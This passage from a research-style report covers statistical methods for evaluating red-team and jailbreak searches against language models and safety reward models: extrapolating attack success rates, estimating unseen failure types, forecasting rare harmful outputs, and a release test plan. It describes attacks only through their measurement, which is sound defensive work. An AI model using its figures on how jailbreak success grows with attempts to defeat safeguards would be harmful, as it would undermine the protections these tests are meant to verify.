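where a comes from the fit. If 40% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and a is 0.3, the formula predicts about 70% after 1,000. With 100 attempts per request, their predictions for 1,000 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible to break, was off by 12.04. The better method still predicted too little success in nine of twelve cases, by up to six points.

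These experiments attacked language models, but a developer could apply the same formula to a reward model by treating each candidate response as an attempt. The formula assumes that attempts are independent. A search like Adv-RM violates this assumption because it learns from the scores of earlier responses, so it may improve much faster than the formula predicts.

For the same reason, Kaur counts an entire adaptive search as one trial, however many responses it tries. If 30 runs from independent starting points all fail, the tester can say with 95% confidence that such a run succeeds less than 9.5% of the time. This bound does not apply to a different search, such as a longer one or one that writes another kind of text.

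A failed search is stronger evidence that a model is acceptable when the search distinguishes well between acceptable and unacceptable models. Kaur gives the example of a search that succeeds against 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unacceptable fall by a factor of nine (0.9/0.1). If the search also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, because it counts trivial errors as successes, a failure reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5 (0.15/0.1). Researchers can estimate the search's success rate against unacceptable models by deliberately planting flaws.

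### Failure types nobody has seen

When a search does find failures, the pattern of repeats gives some idea of what it has missed. The Good-Turing estimate, which grew out of wartime codebreaking, is

chance that the next failure is of an unseen type ≈ (types seen exactly once) / (failures found)

If 200 failures include 12 types that occurred once each, the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new type is 12/200, or 6%. A tester can't tell from this estimate how harmful the unseen types are or how many remain, since one type or a hundred could make up the 6%. To estimate the chance per attempt, the tester can divide by the number of attempts instead of failures, as in *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011). If the 200 failures came from 10,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt produces a new type of failure is about 12/10,000, or 0.12%.

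The estimate assumes that the failures are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Even when they are, it can be imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a general guarantee that the error for 200 samples is within about 36 percentage points at 95% confidence, although the typical error may be much smaller. Searches guided by feedback violate the assumption, and *STADS* (2018), which applies ecologists' methods for counting species to software testing, warns that they can produce sudden surges of new types. The estimate also depends on how failures are divided into types, because splitting one common type into many rare ones increases the number of types seen once.

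Another approach compares the failure types found by two searches. If one finds 30 types, another finds 24, and 18 are common to both, the standard capture-recapture estimate of the total is 30 × 24/18 = 40. The two searches have found 36 types between them, so about four remain unfound. The estimate assumes the searches are independent. If both tend to find the same easy failures, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) notes that no data can test the assumption needed to estimate the total.

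Red-teaming studies generally use other measures. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, reports six, including the rate of discovery, the number of threat categories reached and novelty, but doesn't estimate unseen failure types. Researchers have used capture-recapture to estimate how complete a language model's security audit is. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts Good-Turing to deployed machine-learning systems and notes that few others have connected the two. The estimate would take a red team almost no extra work, since it requires only a count of each type of failure.

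### Forecasting rare failures

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict failures that have not yet occurred in testing. For each prompt, they measure the probability p that the model produces a given bad output, which may be tiny even if no sampled output is bad. They convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

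log(share of prompts with a score above ψ) = aψ + b

They then extend the line to much rarer prompts. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts has a p of one in a million and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has a p of one in a thousand. The exponent has halved, from −6 to −3, and along the line it halves again with every tenfold increase in rarity. The riskiest 1 in 10,000 would have a p of about 3%, and the riskiest 1 in 100,000 about 18%.

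Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so some forecasts missed by far more than a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

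The method assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that nobody adapts them to the model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports that estimates of rare behaviour vary substantially with the model and the distribution of prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of 7,725 queries to make reliable forecasts for the other 70%. But the queries were 309 questions with 25 paraphrases each, so if versions of one question fell on both sides of the split, the forecasts were easier to make than forecasts for new questions.

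Jones and colleagues did not study reward models, which give each response a fixed score instead of producing outputs at random. A developer could adapt their forecasting method by defining p as the chance that the policy, given a certain prompt, writes a harmful response that the reward model scores above a safe one. The accuracy of such forecasts is unknown.

### A test plan for a safety reward model

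A developer might want a reward model to choose the best of 16 responses in a public chatbot. Here, the model fails if it selects a harmful response when a safe one was available. Before testing, the developer writes down this definition of failure, the families of attack, the search budgets and the results that would block release, so that nobody can change them afterwards.

An automatic judge can screen the selected responses, but people need to check what it flags. In one audit in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), people agreed with only about 58% to 60% of a judge's reports of harm. The developer should also run the judge on known failures to see how many it misses. The tests should use the exact reward model intended for release, because a retrained copy may have different weaknesses, as the paper's title suggests.

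The table shows what favourable results would allow the developer to claim.

| Test | Result | Justified claim |
|---|---|---|
| People label 300 random policy responses and the 300 with the most ensemble disagreement | More errors in the second group | Disagreement helps choose what to label next |
| Best-of-16 selection on 6,000 independent prompts from recent use | No failures | With 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 2,000 selections on such prompts are failures |
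| Leave-one-family-out training on eight families of attack | Acceptable results on all eight | The training method copes with each of these families without examples of it |
| Thirty independent runs of a search that found planted flaws in 18 of 20 altered models | No run succeeds | With 95% confidence, such a run succeeds less than 9.5% of the time |
| Rare-failure forecast for 100,000 prompts from a test of 1,000 | Highest risk of 1% per response | The true figure may well be between 0.1% and 10%, so more testing is needed |

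The upper limit on the failure rate among selected responses depends on how many failures the judge catches. If it catches only 90% of known failures, the limit rises from 0.05% to about 0.056%. Checking a few hundred unflagged responses by hand is no substitute for testing the judge on known failures, because finding no failures in 600 of them would show only that the failure rate among unflagged responses is at most 0.5%.

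The eight families are a very small sample, even if each contains thousands of responses. If they were drawn at random from all the families attackers might use, success on all eight would be compatible with failure on up to 31% of the rest. Attackers choose families deliberately, so the real figure could be higher. The search result has a similar weakness, because planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

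The response to an unfavourable result depends on which test produced it. Two failures in the 6,000 selections would raise the upper limit to about 1 in 950, and the developer would have to decide whether that is tolerable. A failure on translation alone might justify releasing the chatbot only in languages that the training pairs include. If the search finds failures, the developer can sort them into types, estimate the share still unseen and retrain. The final test should then use a different search, because the old one helped produce the training data.

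A failure rate of 1 in 2,000 means 500 failures in a million answers, which may be acceptable for mildly offensive replies but not for usable instructions to make a weapon. If the developer later uses the reward model for reinforcement learning, the policy's responses will change and the limit from the 6,000 selections will no longer apply, so the developer would need to repeat that test on each new version of the policy.
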